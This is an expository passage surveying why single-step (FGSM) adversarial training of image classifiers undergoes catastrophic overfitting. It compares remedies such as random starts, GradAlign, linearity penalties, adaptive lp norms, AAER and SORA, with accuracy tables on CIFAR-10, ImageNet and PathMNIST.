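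That last symptom is consistent with the loophole. When r is negative and larger in magnitude than the penalty, the perturbation meant to raise the loss lowers it. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows the corresponding distortion in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. By the end of training, PGD produced a much higher average loss than FGSM at 8/255. For a PGD-trained network, the difference stayed small throughout training.

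A random start often only postpones the collapse. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Wong and colleagues' fastest run lasted 15 epochs, so it ended well before that point.

### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues suggest that starting FGSM from a random point makes the training examples more varied. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε or −ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. The earlier random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues has a similar limitation. When its random step and gradient step are both ε/2, each pixel changes by 0 or ±ε. Wong and colleagues trained a digit network on examples from this attack, and it classified over 90% of them correctly but only 18% of digits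 under 20-step PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue instead that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. If the random start and the sign of the gradient are independent, a step of ε followed by clipping gives a mean squared change of 2ε²/3 per pixel, compared with ε² for plain FGSM. A step of 1.25ε gives 0.79ε². A step of 2ε pushes every pixel to its limit whatever the starting point, which removes the advantage. Wong and colleagues' network collapsed at this step size.

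But shorter perturbations can't be the whole explanation. A later method, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and no clipping, and Teymourian and colleagues credit these changes with better accuracy. Without clipping, even noise between −ε and ε followed by a step of ε gives a mean squared change of 4ε²/3, which is more than plain FGSM gives.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps mainly by letting training recover after a collapse, because it sometimes still finds a damaging direction. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training failed for good after about 15,000 batches. This shows that a random start isn't necessary if something else repairs the network, though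 it doesn't rule out that a random start also makes collapses rarer.

### Aligning the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, acts on the linear approximation directly. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\big(1-\cos(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta))\big),$$

where η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the penalty's weight. If the loss were exactly linear, the two gradients would be identical and the penalty would be zero. Since the cosine ignores length, GradAlign allows a steep loss as long as its direction stays the same. Flattening the loss is left to the adversarial examples.

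A result in Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, helps explain why alignment matters. The best ℓ2 perturbation on the boundary of the budget has to point along the gradient at the perturbed image. An attacker can search for such a perturbation by repeatedly taking a full-length step along the latest gradient, which is the Frank–Wolfe attack with η = 1. If the first step leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, the search has converged. The resulting point satisfies the condition for an optimum, but a better one may exist.

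A remedy is more necessary at large budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% robust accuracy after random-start FGSM training and 30.7% after ten-step PGD training. The disadvantage of GradAlign is the extra computation it requires, because its penalty contains gradients that training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights.

### Measuring and penalising the linearisation error

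Qin and colleagues had already measured the distortion in 2019. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, varied the number of PGD steps, and tracked γ, the largest linearisation error within that budget.

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
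| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7 | 45.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 46.1 |

Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an error of order 10 means the linear approximation is useless. Between two and four steps, γ falls by a factor of about 100 and the network becomes robust. Going from four to 16 steps gains only another 0.2 points. Two steps can be enough, since other researchers use two-step PGD as a working baseline, but they don't guarantee robustness.

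Qin and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the error itself. Earlier they had shown that the loss can't change by more than |δᵀ∇ₓL| + γ, so they minimise

$$L(x)+\lambda\gamma+\mu\,|\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL|,$$

where δ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is furthest off, and λ and μ are weights. The γ term closes the loophole and the last term keeps the loss flat. They also replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, because the method assumes a smooth loss.

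The penalty still needs an inner search, but for the largest linearisation error. The table compares it with PGD training, using the strongest attack run in each case.

| Data and budget | PGD training: clean, % | PGD training: robust, % | Linearity penalty: clean, % | Linearity penalty: robust, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.1 | 48.8 | 86.8 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 69.2 | 39.7 | 72.7 | 47.0 |
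| ImageNet, 16/255 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 51.2 | 6.1 |

At the time, 47% was the best reported result for ImageNet at 4/255. The penalty needed two inner steps there instead of 30, and training on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips took 7 hours instead of 36. Training time fell less than the number of inner steps, probably in part because differentiating the gradient in the last term took extra time. At 16/255 the penalty needed ten steps and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points without improving robustness.

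The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence of a speed advantage, because those runs used 10 or 15 inner steps. The lead in accuracy was also small. Under the same attack, a larger network with the penalty reached 52.8% accuracy, and the published TRADES network, which has a different architecture, reached 52.6%.

With fewer inner steps, the penalty can fail as FGSM training does. When Qin and colleagues used only the γ term, a two-step search gave 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a one-step search gave 1.6%. Clean accuracy with one step was 93.0%, so training had fitted the images but kept the linearisation error small only at the points the one-step search reached.

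### Cheaper penalties and other norms

ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, also penalises departures from linearity. It compares the loss at a point between two perturbed images with the value a straight line would give, so training doesn't have to differentiate a gradient. In Teymourian and colleagues' comparison on medical images, ELLE avoided the collapse but used substantially more time or memory than the least demanding one-step methods.

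Mehouachi and Jabari change the norm instead of adding a penalty. They noticed that catastrophic overfitting is common in ℓ∞ training but absent from their ℓ2 training, so they train on the closed-form ℓp perturbation, with p between 2 and infinity. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, p values of 32 or more delayed catastrophic overfitting without preventing it. Low values prevented it but gave less robustness against ℓ∞ attacks, and values of about 16 to 32 worked best.

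They attribute the collapse to a few pixels dominating the gradient. They measure this with a *participation ratio*, (‖∇ₓL‖₁/‖∇ₓL‖₂)², which is 1 if only one coordinate of the gradient is nonzero and n if all n coordinates have equal magnitude. For the earlier gradient (3, −1, 0.5) it is about 2. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the cosine between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, here 0.81. The ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins, so their adaptive method lowers p as the gradient becomes more concentrated.

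Changing p also changes the size of the perturbation. With p = 32 and 3,072 pixel values, a perturbation that changes all values equally can change each by only 78% of ε, and with p = 16 by only 61%. Some of the stability may therefore come from weaker training attacks rather than from the better direction. Matching the lengths of the perturbations would separate the two effects.

The method does scale beyond CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

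| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Adaptive ℓp | 37.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Plain FGSM does as well as the alternatives at 2/255 and collapses only at 6/255. Mehouachi and Jabari copied the first three rows from an earlier paper, so differences in the training set-up may explain some of their method's lead.

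### Shortcuts in the layers

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, looks for the cause of the collapse by comparing the loss surface and the weights of individual layers before, during and after it. He concludes that the network comes to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which give the right answer on one-step examples without making the network truly robust. His method adds adaptive perturbations to the weights during training to disrupt these shortcuts.

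Lin also studies *abnormal adversarial examples*, training perturbations that lower the loss instead of raising it, which happens when r outweighs the gradient penalty. Their number grows when the collapse begins, and training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. A penalty called AAER suppresses them. In an experiment at 16/255, random-start FGSM collapsed in the ninth epoch, while the network trained with AAER stayed robust.

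The two accounts are compatible with the loophole. They describe which layers and examples are involved when the linear approximation fails. But finding that a layer changes during the collapse doesn't show that the collapse started there.

### Setting the step size from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues developed SORA, a method that adapts the step length. They first tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, on FGSM perturbations of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. The loss therefore rose and then fell along the training direction, much like the curve 0.1 + 4t(1 − t). They call this *epsilon overfitting*.

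On such a curve, the best step goes to the top of the hump. Let g be the loss gradient at the starting point, g′ the gradient after a sign step of size α, and

$$v=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

the share of the original slope that remains. For a quadratic loss with v below 1, the top is at

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-v}.$$

In the example, the slope goes from 4 to −4 over the full step, so v = −1 and the best step is half the full step. If v is 1 or more, the slope isn't decreasing and the attacker should take the longest step allowed.

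The estimate adds almost no computation, because updating the weights already requires a backward pass on the perturbed image, and extending that pass to the input gives g′. SORA averages v over previous batches, uses the result for the next batch, and fixes the numerator at 0.02. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

Comparing the directions of the same two gradients also gives an early warning. In one CIFAR-10 run with FGSM, their alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time, but it takes extra computation.

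The next table shows accuracy at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, and on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | PathMNIST: clean, % | PathMNIST: robust, % | ImageNet-100: clean, % | ImageNet-100: robust, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
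| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

N-FGSM and AAER do well on standard benchmarks but fail almost completely on PathMNIST, so testing a remedy on CIFAR-10 alone can be misleading. Teymourian and colleagues used the same configuration of each method on every dataset, which favours a method that adapts itself. They report that tuning the other methods for PathMNIST either failed or worsened their results on other datasets.

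Tests on PathMNIST suggest that most of the gain comes from the curvature estimate. Removing the estimate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random choice of step size lowered it by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, however, the dataset that most of this research uses, the estimate had little effect on the step size, because SORA used the longest allowed step, 2ε, for nearly all of training. At ε = 8/255, the formula reaches this cap whenever at least 68% of the slope remains.

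### One step or several?

Claims that one-step training matches multi-step training depend on the comparison. Wong and colleagues' 46.1% is slightly above the published figure for PGD training, 45.8%, but that figure comes from a different network and a weaker test. Their own PGD run reached 50.7%. These are the direct comparisons, all with a random start for the one-step attack:

| Data and budget | One-step training, robust accuracy | PGD training, robust accuracy | PGD steps |
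|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 88.8% | 89.9% | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.1% | 50.7% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 22.2% | 30.7% | 10 |

Wong and colleagues checked the digit result by exact computation as well as by attacks. For two small networks, they found that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could change the classification of 96.8% of digits after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

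Most of the reported speedup from one-step training comes from other changes to the training procedure. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 83 hours for the original PGD code on the same hardware. But PGD training took only 17 minutes with the same learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic, so the one-step attack itself made training less than three times faster.

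The evidence on larger images is more limited. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compare one-step training with "free" adversarial training, not PGD training. Free training updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass and repeats each batch several times. At 4/255, one-step training reached 30.2% robust accuracy in 12 hours, and free training reached 31.1% in 52 hours. Free training's clean accuracy was 5 points higher. Mehouachi and Jabari's ImageNet table contains only one-step methods. Qin and colleagues compare their penalty with 30-step PGD training, but they tested on only 1,000 images and left out their strongest attack because it would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, that attack had lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by a further 5 points.
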